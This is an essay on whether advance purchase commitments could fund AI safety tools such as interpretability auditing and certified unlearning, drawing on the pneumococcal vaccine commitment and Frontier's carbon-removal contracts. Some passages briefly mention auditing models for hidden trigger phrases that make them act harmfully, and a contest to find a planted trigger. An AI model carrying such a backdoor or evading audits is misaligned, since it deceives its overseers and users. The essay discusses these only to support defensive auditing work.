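# Designing an advance purchase commitment for AI safety tools

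## What an advance purchase commitment is and when it fits

An advance purchase commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, provided it meets a specification the buyer sets in advance. Governments and charities make such promises when a product would do a lot of good but the people who need it cannot pay enough for any firm to develop it. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way towards pneumococcal vaccines for low-income countries. Since 2022 Frontier, a buyers' fund led by the payments company Stripe, has made similar commitments to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

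A few writers have since suggested an advance purchase commitment for AI safety, the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or behaviour their developers never intended. The 2026 contest essay *Pulling on AI safety with money* observes that philanthropic and company money reaches this work mainly through salaries at the leading AI companies and grants to universities and non-profit groups. A purchase commitment would instead pay for finished tools. Whether that is sensible depends a good deal on how precisely anyone can describe the tool before it exists.

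### Push and pull funding

Economists call research grants push funding because they pay for work whether or not it succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a typical example, the Alignment Project. The institute and its partners have put together £27 million, and a first cohort of 60 projects receives grants to study how to make AI systems do what people intend.

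In pull funding, the funder announces what it wants and what it will pay, then pays only for a verified result, so the supplier bears the cost of failure. An August 2026 essay from the Center for Global Development, a think tank that has worked on vaccine commitments for two decades, recommends it where funders know what they need but not who is best placed to provide it. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes it as a supplement to push funding, such as grants, and useful because a funder choosing projects in advance knows less about their prospects than the researchers do.

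Four pull instruments matter for what follows. They differ in who gets the money, at what point, and in return for what.

| Instrument | Who receives the money | When | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Whoever reaches a fixed target, or whoever beats the other entrants | Once, after judging | The achievement itself |
| Milestone payment | Each participant that completes a stage | At every stage | Partial progress towards a target |
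| Advance market commitment (AMC) | Any supplier whose product meets the specification | As users buy the product, until the fund runs out | Units that somebody has chosen to buy |
| Offtake agreement | One named supplier | On delivery | A set quantity at a set price |

*How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), a practical guide by Nan Ransohoff of Frontier published in Works in Progress, defines an advance market commitment (AMC) as a promise to buy or subsidise something in the future if someone can invent and produce it. In the subsidised form, the user pays part of the price and the fund adds a top-up on each unit sold. An AMC ties payment to use, whereas a prize rewards an invention whether or not anyone uses it. An offtake agreement is less open than an AMC because the buyer picks the supplier before seeing the product. The American government's Covid-19 contract with Pfizer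 was close to an offtake agreement. It promised $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

Real programmes mix these features, and the terms have no standard definitions. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) uses "procurement contract" for any agreement to buy an innovative product from a specified supplier, including offtake agreements.

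### The hold-up problem

A firm may need a promise to buy its product even if the product is worth having and a buyer would presumably turn up once it exists. The reason is the timing of the bargain, which is easiest to show with invented figures.

Suppose a start-up could build a tool that helps auditors search an AI model for hidden behaviour. Developing it would cost an unrecoverable $60 million, and supplying it to its one large buyer would cost another $20 million. The tool is worth $200 million to that buyer, so any price between $80 million and $200 million would leave both better off. But they settle the price after the start-up has spent the $60 million. By then the start-up is better off selling at any price above $20 million than not selling, and the buyer knows it. They are bargaining over $180 million, the tool's value minus the cost of supplying it. If the buyer is strong enough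 to keep three quarters of that, the price is $65 million. After supply costs, the start-up has $45 million left, $15 million less than it spent on development. A start-up that foresees this won't build the tool, even though the buyer would have been willing to pay $100 million for it.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. The example simplifies the model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020), where a firm first invests and then bargains with a donor. Let β be the firm's bargaining weight, V the value of the product, c the running cost and R the cost of development. The firm invests only if β(V − c) is at least R, so with the figures above β must be at least one third. A binding promise to pay $100 million, made before the firm invests, solves the problem. The start-up earns $20 million and the buyer is $100 million better off.

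Risk raises the price the buyer must promise. If the start-up has only an even chance of being paid, because the science may fail or a rival may finish first, the promise has to reach $140 million for the venture to break even. A firm that succeeds will then have spent $80 million and collected $140 million, and it will look overpaid to anyone who has forgotten the odds. The buyer will therefore be most tempted to reopen the price on the riskiest products, which are also the ones that most needed the promise.

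Kremer, Levin and Snyder assume that the donor locks the fund in an escrow account and can spend it on nothing else. They note that if the donor could divert the money, the basic form of AMC would give the firm no incentive to invest.

Kremer and colleagues also distinguish products by how close they are to completion. For a vaccine already in late trials, the remaining task is mostly building factories. A distant product needs a larger subsidy, because the subsidy has to encourage research as well, and it is harder to describe in a contract. A product may satisfy every clause and still be of little use, for reasons nobody foresaw. They therefore want the user to make a small copayment, which they compare to a "kill switch" because the donors pay nothing if no country thinks the vaccine is worth even a small sum.

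### Two candidate products

Interpretability is the attempt to understand how an AI model works internally. A language model's behaviour comes from training, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the outputs are good, so developers can see what the model does without knowing why. Researchers use interpretability tools to examine the model's internal activity and try to identify which information it is using and how that leads to an answer. An auditor could use these tools to look for something ordinary questioning would miss, such as a trigger phrase that makes a well-behaved model act harmfully.

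The Center for Global Development essay lists four reasons why markets undersupply inventions, and three of them plausibly apply to AI safety tools. First, much of the benefit goes to people who never buy the product. If an audit stops the release of a dangerous model, the public gains but pays the toolmaker nothing. Second, imitators can copy a published method at little cost. Third, a few large buyers can force the price below the cost of invention. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each also controls access to the models the tool has to work on. The fourth reason, political pressure on prices, has more to do with medicines in a crisis. Developers have their own uses for interpretability, which helps them find faults in what they sell, so some tools will appear without any donor. A shortage is more likely in tools for outside auditors, whose findings could delay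 a launch.

Unlearning means removing particular data or knowledge from a trained model, such as the medical records of a person who has asked for their deletion, or knowledge of how to make a pathogen more transmissible. The sure method is to train a new model without the offending material, but that is very expensive for a large model, so unlearning techniques try to reach the same result by altering the existing one. Certified unlearning adds a mathematical bound on how far the result can differ from a model that was never trained on the data. The certificate covers only the data, and a model can lose every trace of one document but still have learned the same facts from another. A buyer who wants dangerous knowledge removed therefore needs more than certified removal of a file.

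The market here is weak for a different reason. The company that runs the model pays for the procedure and bears any loss of quality, while the benefit goes to the people in the records or to the possible victims of misuse. Customers also struggle to tell a model that has lost some knowledge from one that only declines to discuss it, so a careful supplier finds it hard to charge more than a careless one.

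### Proposals for a safety commitment

A 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed an AMC for "AI safety infrastructure". Donors would publish a specification. If a vendor built a tool that met it, the donors would top up the price for an initial amount of use by qualifying AI labs. The suggested products were interpretability tools that work at scale, third-party audit services and secure computing clusters. These fall between research and product, so they suit neither grantmakers nor investors.

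The argument for the proposal is that grantmaking depends on a small number of people with the judgement to choose projects, so its capacity grows with their headcount, however much money is available. The amount available may soon grow a great deal. The seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, an essay prize announcement from the funding platform Manifund, quotes an estimate of $37.8 billion for the seven pledges together. As an illustration, the forum author supposed that 30% of this might go to AI safety, which would be about $11 billion over a period of years. On this view, tripling the number of grantmakers would not be enough, because every dollar granted would still require skilled labour.

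Sources disagree about whether a shortage of grantmakers is what holds AI safety back. Hiring them is certainly slow, and *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* mentions an application deadline that was extended because too few people had applied. But *From a grants economy to a gifts economy* blames a shortage of talent and ideas, and argues that even a thousand times as many grantmakers could not spend the money well. An AMC might help with talent, since it is open to firms that no grantmaker has heard of. It helps less with ideas, because somebody has to decide which tool is worth buying before the offer can go out. That decision also takes skilled people, but only once, at the start, rather than for every project. *Pulling on AI safety with money* uses an estimate from Claude that planning the pneumococcal AMC cost one to two million dollars, about a thousandth of the fund.

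The forum post describes the commitment in a single sentence, with an X in place of the sum. Other writers have suggested related ideas in about as much detail. A commenter on Pinsent's (2024) *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a summary of Ransohoff's guide on the same forum, said a group was already thinking about an AMC for "AI safety credits" and invited collaborators, but didn't explain what a credit would be. In July 2026, Delaney's *AI safety prizes* suggested an AMC for a set number of devices that would restrict a data centre to running existing AI models, so that nobody could train new ones there. *Pulling on AI safety with money* favours prizes worth billions of dollars in total. It proposes first spending a few million dollars on deciding what to reward, and gives the example of $1.2 billion for automated circuit tracing, an interpretability technique that follows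 the steps by which a model arrives at an output.

The specialists in pull funding have not taken up this idea. The Market Shaping Accelerator, whose director wrote the Center for Global Development essay, has designed a slate of commitments worth $10 billion to $12 billion and is offering it particularly to the new AI philanthropists. The slate ranges from sensors for drinking water to a vaccine against methane from livestock, but includes nothing on AI safety. None of the four winning Manifund entries on funding proposes a pull mechanism, according to the organiser's summaries. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for outside assessments. This would give auditors an income, and so perhaps some money to spend on tools, but it includes no commitment to the firms that might build them.

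### Can anyone specify the product?

The specialists may be silent because AI safety is a poor fit for advance purchase commitments. Clancy and colleagues offer three questions that can help check this. Before choosing a mechanism, they would have a funder ask whether it can state the problem it wants people to work on, whether it can specify what would count as a solution in terms someone can verify, and whether it can identify the most capable performers in advance. Each yes allows a more complete contract and makes more mechanisms viable. Four of the six rows in their table cover funders who can state the problem. The last column below lists the mechanisms they mark as making the best use of what the funder knows.

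| Row | Problem | Solution | Performer | Favoured mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Relative prize |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Coordinated research programme, research joint venture, R&D contract |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | No | Absolute prize, milestone payments, AMC, per-unit subsidy |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Procurement contract, project-based grant, loan instruments |

An AMC fits row 5. It can also work in row 6, although the funder could do better there by contracting directly, but it does not work in rows 3 and 4. Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as their example of a known problem whose solution cannot yet be described. A policymaker may be sure that AI systems pose risks but not know what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one. That puts AI safety in row 3 or row 4. A funder who knows the right teams should sign research contracts with them.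 One who does not could offer a relative prize for the best entry by a certain date, because judges can often rank entries even when nobody could have specified in advance what was good enough.

This is the main objection to a purchase commitment for AI safety, because a vague target brings back the hold-up problem. Suppose the contract promises payment for "a tool that makes models safer". A buyer who wants to keep the money can claim that the tool falls short, and a court will struggle to rule otherwise. Suppliers can foresee this and will invest less. Escrow doesn't protect them, since the money stays in the account until someone rules that the product qualifies. Something similar has happened with prizes. According to *Pulling on AI safety with money*, XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology competitions, changed the rules of one contest midway. Several teams met the objective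 criteria, but XPRIZE awarded no grand prize because they failed a subjective judging round.

A buyer would commit to a specific tool rather than to "AI safety" as a whole. Clancy and colleagues draw the same distinction in another area. "Work to improve pandemic preparedness" is too loose to pay on, but a contract can specify a vaccine at least 75% effective against two genera of coronavirus. Medical buyers set out such requirements in a target product profile, which lists properties with a minimum and a preferred level for each, and a verifier independent of both sides decides whether a product meets it. The same approach might work for a narrow safety tool. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment, or even to a part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize, but thinks some interpretability problems are easy to check. Delaney cites a $50,000 competition in which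 the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel invited people to find a trigger hidden in a published model. The organisers had planted the trigger, so they knew the right answer. For unlearning, certificates already include a mathematical bound that a contract can specify.

I find the reply persuasive as far as it goes.

 

Its weak point is the gap between what the test measures and what the buyer wants. A vaccine trial counts cases of the disease, whereas a search for planted triggers measures how well a tool finds faults that a tester thought of planting. The faults that worry people most are those that arise unintentionally in training. The copayment is also less of a safeguard here. A health ministry that helps pay for a vaccine wants it to work, but an AI lab that helps pay for an auditing tool is choosing how it will be inspected, and might be content with a tool that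 finds little. If auditors made the copayment instead of the labs, their willingness to pay would be better evidence that the tool works.

The third question also matters. If only a few known teams could build a serious interpretability tool, row 6 applies, and an offtake agreement with one of them may be cheaper than an open offer. In the earlier example, a start-up that faced no rival and no scientific risk would have needed $80 million to break even, compared with $140 million at even odds. Security is another reason to choose a known team. The tools need access to the inside of a model, and Clancy and colleagues recommend closely vetted teams for work involving information that cannot circulate freely. Donors who want outsiders to compete would probably have to supply test models whose internals anyone may examine.

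A university group or a young company has to finance years of work before an AMC pays anything. Clancy and colleagues warn that pull funding can lower the chance of success by shutting out capable teams that are short of cash. Delaney sees an advantage for donors in paying late, because their investments may grow in the meantime. A reader pointed out that this holds only if the donor expects higher returns than the supplier does; otherwise the supplier discounts the later payment by as much as the donor gains. Adding milestone payments or grants to the commitment would ease the problem, but would require some of the labour that the forum author hoped to save.

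A commenter on *Pulling on AI safety with money* argued that many problems in technical alignment have no robust measure of success, and that where one exists, an AI system may already be able to work on the problem by trial and error. The targets precise enough for a purchase contract would then be the ones that least need it. The author replied that AI systems do research best when they get a steady signal of improvement, and that pull funding suits cases where the end point is explicit but the route is unknown. That answer gets weaker as AI systems improve. The commitment could still be useful, since someone has to pay for the computing and turn the result into a tool that auditors can use, but a price fixed several years ahead could turn out far too high.

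Specifications can also become outdated. Delaney warns that a prize tied to a particular interpretability approach could lose most of its relevance within a year, citing the declining interest in sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. A contract that required this technique would have obliged donors to pay for something auditors no longer wanted. The contract could have avoided this by specifying what an auditor must be able to find and letting the supplier choose the method.

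## The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia, meningitis and blood infections. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that it killed more than 700,000 children under five each year in developing countries. American infants had been getting a vaccine since 2000, but its maker, Wyeth, priced it for rich countries, and it didn't protect against some of the strains most common in poor ones.

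Donors set up the first AMC to close this gap, an easier task than the one the idea's inventors had set out to solve. In 2006 Kremer and colleagues had proposed commitments for diseases such as malaria and HIV, for which developing an effective vaccine was still a research problem. In their example, a poor country pays $1 for each person immunised, and donors top this up to $15 for the first 200 million people. After that, the manufacturer must either sell at a low price or license its technology to others. The resulting $3 billion market is about what a new drug of the 1990s typically earned.

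According to Gavi, which buys vaccines for low-income countries and ran the commitment, an independent expert committee chose pneumococcal disease for the pilot. Two better vaccines were already in late-stage trials, one from Wyeth (which Pfizer bought in 2009) and one from GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia and Norway were the five governments behind the $1.5 billion pledge of 2007. They and the Gates Foundation signed binding agreements in June 2009, and the World Bank held the money. Nicaragua gave the first doses in December 2010.

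### Ten-year contracts and shares of the fund

Gavi invited firms to compete for ten-year supply contracts at no more than $3.50 a dose. It expected its 73 eligible countries to need 200 million doses a year, so a firm that promised X million doses a year secured X/200 of the $1.5 billion fund. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year and each secured 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

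The fund paid this out as a top-up on the early doses. Dalberg's *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2013), an evaluation by a consultancy that Gavi hired, describes a top-up of $3.50 on the first 21% of doses in each contract. The percentage follows from the share formula, since $225 million covers about 64 million of the contract's 300 million doses at $3.50 each. A firm received $7 a dose at first and $3.50 later. Over ten years it would collect $1.275 billion, an average of $4.25 a dose, of which 75 cents came from the AMC fund.

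The rest came from Gavi's ordinary budget and from the countries' copayments of 20 cents a dose. Under the original plan of 2 billion doses, the programme would have cost $8.5 billion, so the binding pledges covered less than a fifth of it. For this reason, Dalberg judged the guarantee relatively weak, both legally and financially. A firm would get its money only if countries ordered the vaccine and Gavi kept raising funds, and Gavi's 2011 fundraising round was uncertain when the first contracts began. Three of the four manufacturers Dalberg asked agreed that the binding pledges had been essential, but all three would have preferred guaranteed purchases.

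### The target product profile and its judges

WHO's specification, *Target Product Profile (TPP) for the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)*, set minimum standards for efficacy, safety, dosing, presentation and packaging. Its most specific requirement concerned serotypes, the bacterium's roughly ninety varieties. The serotypes in a vaccine had to account for at least 60% of the samples taken from invasive infections in the target region and include types 1, 5 and 14, the most frequent in Gavi's countries.

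Under this rule, Wyeth's existing vaccine could not qualify because it covered seven serotypes, including 14 but not 1 or 5. GSK's new vaccine covered ten serotypes and Wyeth's new vaccine covered thirteen. Both included all three required types, so they could compete.

According to the explanatory supplement, which Gavi published under the same title in 2008, the drafters' general rule was that every attribute must be "unequivocal and measurable by vaccine developers". They listed desirable properties alongside the essential ones, hoping that firms would compete to exceed the minimum. They avoided tying most attributes to one technology, since protein-based vaccines might arrive later. Only an independent committee could alter the profile, and only to make it less stringent. A supplier that had built a factory to meet the standard could therefore be sure that the buyer would not raise it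 afterwards, which prevented one form of the hold-up problem. The drawback was that the buyer could not tighten a standard that turned out to be too lax, although for some attributes the profile deferred to future WHO guidelines.

A vaccine had to pass two checks. WHO first ran its usual prequalification, the review that a vaccine needs before United Nations agencies will buy it. The Independent Assessment Committee then decided whether the vaccine met the profile. The committee could also adjust the long-term price and settle disputes. According to Gavi, its members had expertise in public health, vaccine economics, contract law, finance and clinical delivery. A separate panel chose the members and checked them for conflicts of interest.

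The committee made four eligibility decisions between 2010 and 2017, two on new vaccines and two on new packaging, and approved the product unanimously each time. In 2017 it met the day after WHO finished its review. So the committee's independence was never tested on a hard case, and most of the technical judgement came from WHO, which already existed and which suppliers already trusted.

A profile that fits the two products nearest to market will also raise suspicions of lobbying. The serotype rule had a sound medical basis, so the fit doesn't prove that firms lobbied for it. But Kremer and colleagues warn that firms have strong reasons to lobby for specifications that include their own approach and exclude a rival's. The danger is greatest for nearly finished products, because their makers know exactly which clause would help them. It grows if donors choose the target first and write the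 details later, because by then the money is already set aside and the designers care more about getting a product to market than about saving money. Kremer and colleagues suggest having several groups design commitments for different products and then compete for the funding.

### Paying for capacity

The original plan for the pilot offered a fixed subsidy on each dose until the fund ran out, with no share formula. An expert group that included Kremer, Levin and Snyder recommended adding the formula. The three later used a model to explain why, so they are partly defending their own advice.

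Suppose there is only one supplier, and donors offer it $1.5 billion at $3.50 a dose, which covers about 430 million doses. The table excludes interest.

| Yearly capacity | Plain subsidy: total collected | Plain subsidy: time taken | Capacity-linked share: total collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million doses | $1.5 billion | 8.6 years | $375 million |
| 100 million doses | $1.5 billion | 4.3 years | $750 million |
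| 200 million doses | $1.5 billion | 2.1 years | $1.5 billion |

Under the plain subsidy, the firm collects the whole fund no matter how big a factory it builds. A bigger factory only brings the money in sooner. If the unspent fund earns interest at the market rate, the firm loses nothing by waiting, so the subsidy gives it no reason to build more. Under the share formula, each extra dose of yearly capacity is worth $7.50.

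Kremer and colleagues derive this from the bargaining model of the previous section. As before, c is the running cost and β the firm's bargaining weight. Let κ be the yearly cost of the capacity to make one dose, and D(p) the quantity at which one more dose is worth exactly p to the donor. A donor that owned the factory would build capacity D(c + κ). A separate firm builds only D(c + κ/β), because it bears the full cost of capacity but keeps only a fraction β of the gains from using it. If β is one half, the firm behaves as if capacity cost twice as much. A plain AMC with a fund of F adds βF to the firm's profit. This amount does not depend on capacity, so the firm builds no more than it would have without the fund. If the firm can claim only the fraction Q/q̂ of the fund, where Q is its capacity and q̂ the target, the added profit becomes βFQ/q̂, which rises with every unit built.

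In this model, the plain subsidy leaves total capacity unchanged even when several suppliers compete, provided that the firms would have used all their capacity anyway. The result depends on the interest on the fund. If the fund loses real value over time, a firm has some reason to hurry.

The share formula helps, but the firm still builds less than the ideal amount. The donor pays the same rate on every unit, so like any dominant buyer it has an incentive to hold the rate down. A contract that paid only for the full target quantity would do better in theory, but the donor would have to know what quantity to demand. That depends on the firm's costs, and the expert group could not narrow the range of plausible costs even after interviewing the industry and hiring consultants. Paying for the factory itself is also risky, because a firm could build a shabby one and abandon it, or sell it once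 the money had arrived. The pilot avoided this risk by basing each firm's share on its promised capacity but paying only as countries bought doses.

### Close and distant targets

Capacity mattered so much here because the research was nearly done. Kremer and colleagues call the pneumococcal vaccines a technologically close target and a malaria vaccine a distant one. Most of the contract's terms depend on this distinction.

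| | Close target | Distant target |
|---|---|---|
| What the supplier still has to fund | Mostly capacity | Research, then capacity |
| What the supplier knows better than the buyer | Its production costs | Whether the science is likely to work |
| How well a contract can describe the product | Fairly completely | Incompletely, so a copayment is a more important test |
| Case for several suppliers | Competition and secure supply | Weaker, because later entrants reduce the reward for being first |

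The last row reflects a disagreement over how many suppliers to reward. The pilot's sponsors wanted several manufacturers and reserved some of the fund for later entrants. An earlier design by Kremer and Rachel Glennerster concentrated the reward on a single supplier, with a price cap to protect buyers and penalties for interrupted supply. Rewarding one supplier makes sense when no vaccine exists, because reserving money for a second and third entrant weakens the incentive to produce the first or makes the programme more expensive. However, long-term price caps and penalty clauses can be hard to enforce, and competition reduces the need for them.

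Kremer and colleagues think distant targets might bring larger benefits, but they see why politicians prefer close ones. A firm with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby than a firm with only an idea, and a minister who backs a distant vaccine may have left office before anyone can use it. They propose launching several commitments together, some likely to succeed quickly and some ambitious.

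### Why the designers preferred to overpay

Nobody outside the firms knew the lowest price they would accept. During early discussions, manufacturers proposed $10 to $20 a dose, though this may have been a bargaining position. The designers wanted both GSK and Pfizer to take part, with one price ceiling for all firms. Dalberg later modelled this uncertainty and estimated that a firm with high production costs had a 60% chance of accepting $3.50.

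Kremer and colleagues argue that in this situation a donor should lean towards paying too much. They compare the actual price of $3.50 a dose with a price of $2. On their figures, 1,000 doses provide 63 years of healthy life, and the lower price would save $1,500. Suppose other health programmes can produce a healthy year for $1,638, the average income per person in Gavi's countries in 2009 and WHO's threshold for a highly cost-effective treatment. The saving would then provide about 0.9 healthy years. But if the firms refuse the lower price, children lose 63 healthy years and the unspent money provides only about two elsewhere, a net loss of about 61.

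They conclude that $3.50 is the better price even if $2 carries only a 4% risk that the firms refuse. This is cautious, since their appendix puts the break-even risk at 1.5% when the donor's alternative costs $1,638 per healthy year. The break-even risk rises as the alternative gets cheaper, to 5.4% at $500 per healthy year and 25.4% at $150, so a donor with excellent alternatives should bargain harder.

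The calculation also treats a refusal as final, but a donor could make a better offer later. The loss would then be a delay of perhaps a year or two rather than the whole benefit of the vaccine. That would raise the acceptable risk of refusal, although a firm that expects a second offer has a strong reason to refuse the first.

The same logic applies to the 20-cent copayment that countries made. Kremer and colleagues calculate that dropping it would have been worthwhile if doing so had raised vaccinations by 4.8%, even if a donor could buy healthy years of life elsewhere for $150 each. India joined only in 2017, and then in just five states. Its full participation would have expanded the programme by about half, so free doses would have been worthwhile if they had a 9% chance of persuading India to participate fully. The copayment also tests demand, but this matters less when trials have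 already established the vaccine's properties.

### The dispute over the price

Critics accused the programme of giving excessive profits to multinational companies that already sold the vaccine in rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, renewed this criticism as the Covid-19 vaccine facility COVAX was borrowing the model. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) called for a close, critical review before the approach spread further.

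Kremer and colleagues respond to the complaint that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. They argue that the right benchmark is the lowest price at which a firm will take part, which may be much higher than the manufacturing cost. The top-up might not cover the cost of new capacity, and a firm may fear that a low price for Gavi will lead richer customers to demand the same. They also note that in 2020, lower-income countries in the Americas were paying at least $12 a dose and the US government $137.

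But they concede part of the criticism. Both firms joined although one probably had much higher costs, and both stayed when the price fell to $2.90, so at least one would probably have accepted less. Dalberg's estimates support this. Dalberg estimated that firms needed a return of 10% to 20% a year, and in most of its scenarios they earned at least that. A low-cost firm that sold 750 million doses at $3.50 could have reached that range without any top-up, but a high-cost firm would have needed a price of at least $4 and investment of no more than $150 million to do the same. Much of the apparent overpayment therefore came from the decision to attract two suppliers at a single price. A donor could have spent less by attracting only the low-cost firm, but would then have depended on a single supplier.

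### What the commitment achieved

Supply grew from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million a year from 2016, according to the final evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), which Dalberg also carried out. By the end of 2020 Gavi's countries had received 1.16 billion doses, and the fund had paid out $1.31 billion. Pfizer received $698 million of this, GSK $540 million and the Serum Institute of India $75 million. Pfizer received the most because its vaccine was in greater demand. Of the 60 countries that had introduced a vaccine, 46 initially chose Pfizer's.

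GSK reported spending $400 million on capacity, and Pfizer reported spending more than $100 million. GSK told the evaluators that the commitment had given it the confidence to invest, but both firms had planned some of this expansion before the commitment launched. The new capacity also didn't arrive in time to prevent shortages. A production problem at GSK in 2013 cut that year's supply by 14 million doses, and Bangladesh and Nigeria waited more than a year longer than planned.

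Firms also complained about the demand forecasts. Gavi and UNICEF, which handled the purchasing, repeatedly forecast more demand than appeared, and only a small share of the forecast purchases was legally binding. Manufacturers were left with unsold stock and began to rely on their own forecasts. This was a serious weakness because the scheme was meant to convince firms that the demand was real.

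Coverage has risen substantially but remains incomplete. By 2018, nearly half of the children in Gavi's countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. SECURE PCV's *What's New in Pneumococcal Disease Control* (2026) puts worldwide coverage at 67% in 2024, ranging from 88% in South-East Asia to 23% in the Western Pacific. Kremer and colleagues credit the vaccine's introduction with saving about 700,000 lives by 2020.

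It is much harder to establish how many of those lives the AMC saved. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without it, or at what price. As a partial substitute, they use the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine. At the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer children would have been immunised, and more than 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost.

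The comparison probably overstates the AMC's effect. Dalberg found that officials in the countries it studied knew little about the commitment and had introduced the vaccine because the disease was common, Gavi encouraged it and doses were available. Some had turned to it partly because the rotavirus vaccine was in short supply, so the shortage widened the gap between the two vaccines by both slowing rotavirus introductions and encouraging pneumococcal ones. Gavi had also decided in 2006, before the donors made their pledge, to offer the pneumococcal vaccine.

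Even a small effect might justify the money. If the AMC caused the entire gap, the $1.31 billion in subsidies comes to about $110 per healthy year, before counting the ordinary cost of the vaccines. If it caused a tenth of the gap, the figure is about $1,100, which is still below the WHO threshold but well above what the best alternatives might cost.

The evidence on research is less favourable. Dalberg found no sign that the commitment sped up the development of new vaccines, and all five manufacturers it interviewed agreed. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their products before the commitment launched. The Serum Institute's vaccine arrived in 2020, five years late, and a Gates Foundation grant helped pay for it. Gavi's market is only about a tenth of the world market by value, so it was unlikely to dominate a company's research plans.

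The commitment did encourage more modest innovation. Pfizer and GSK each developed a four-dose vial, which is cheaper and takes up less refrigerated space. The vials required new formulations, clinical studies and fresh approval from WHO, and one of the companies doubted it would have invested without the AMC. The vaccine also reached Gavi's countries a year after its first regulatory approval, compared with an average of seven years for vaccines such as rotavirus.

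Price competition was weak, partly because a firm's total subsidy depended only on the volume in its contract. The fund topped each early dose up to $7, so a firm that charged $2 instead of $3.50 received a larger subsidy per dose, $5 instead of $3.50, but the same total. The Serum Institute's contract for 100 million doses entitled it to $75 million whatever it charged, and a lower price only brought the money in sooner. Its vaccine cost about a third less than its rivals', yet SECURE PCV counts only nine low- and middle-income countries using the cheapest product.

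Gavi reports in the English summary of the evaluation that almost everyone involved considered the pilot a success. Dalberg's main reservation was that Gavi had never made clear whether it cared more about expanding production or encouraging new vaccines. Paying the first two suppliers generously served the first aim, while reserving money for a third served the second.

### Which target each AI safety product resembles

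An interpretability tool for auditors is mostly a distant target. Researchers have tools that work on some problems, but the methods change so quickly that a buyer cannot describe the finished product as confidently as a vaccine in its last trials, which has a fixed composition and agreed trial measures. The commitment would have to pay for research, and a copayment by auditors would be more useful than it was for the pneumococcal vaccine. The pilot offers little reassurance that a commitment can stimulate this research, since Dalberg found no evidence that the pilot achieved its research objective.

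Certified unlearning is harder to classify as a close or distant target. Removing particular records resembles a close target because it can be specified precisely, but it is uncertain whether a supplier can meet the mathematical bound on a large model at a bearable cost, and doing so may still take research. Removing dangerous knowledge is a distant target because the buyer would first have to define what it means for the knowledge to be gone.

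Neither product needs a factory, as a vaccine does, because software costs almost nothing to copy. In the model of Kremer and colleagues, a commitment does nothing useful for capacity when capacity is nearly free. The scarce resources would be trained auditors and the computing needed to run the tool on each new model. A buyer could link shares of a fund to the number of models a supplier commits to serve each year, but this would make sense only once the tool worked.

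Both products also lack an estimate of benefit like the 63 healthy years per 1,000 doses. The argument for a generous price depends on such an estimate, because the donor has to weigh what would be lost if a supplier refused against the other uses of the money. On this reasoning, a donor who thinks an auditing tool might prevent a catastrophe will accept almost any overpayment, whereas one who expects it to find a few extra faults should hold out for a lower price.

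## Frontier's carbon-removal contracts

Gavi bought vaccines that were almost finished and that WHO already knew how to test. Frontier had neither advantage when it launched in April 2022. According to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), only a dozen or so companies were then trying to remove carbon dioxide from the air permanently, and no independent body had rules for checking their results. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey still backed it, with an initial commitment that Giving Green, an adviser to climate donors, puts at $925 million by 2030.

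The suppliers use different methods. Some use machines to pull carbon dioxide out of the air (direct air capture). Some spread crushed rock on fields, where it reacts with carbon dioxide as it weathers, and some add alkaline minerals to the sea so that the water absorbs more of the gas. Others bury plant waste before it can rot. But they all sell the same unit, one metric ton of carbon dioxide taken from the air and stored for at least 1,000 years.

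### How Frontier buys

Stripe owns Frontier, which arranges carbon-removal purchases for its members. Each member commits at least $10 million (Frontier, *How to participate*). Members decide how much to spend each year, and Frontier combines these amounts into one budget and looks for suppliers (Frontier, *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*).

Frontier judges suppliers by eight criteria. A method must, for instance, have a path to costing less than $100 a ton and to removing more than half a billion tons a year. These are judgements about a technology's prospects, which no verifier could settle at the time of purchase. So although Frontier calls itself an AMC, a supplier can't qualify simply by meeting a published specification, as a vaccine maker could under Gavi's scheme. The pledge showed entrepreneurs that buyers existed, but only a signed contract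 protected a start-up from the hold-up problem.

To get a contract, a supplier must submit an application with a detailed cost model, undergo a review by staff and outside experts, and host a half-day site visit, according to Frontier's *Apply for offtake*. Frontier then writes a memo on the project's potential and risks, and the buyers question the company directly. Each buyer signs the same contract with the supplier, with its own volume filled in. Frontier has examined more than 500 companies this way and draws on over 60 technical reviewers.

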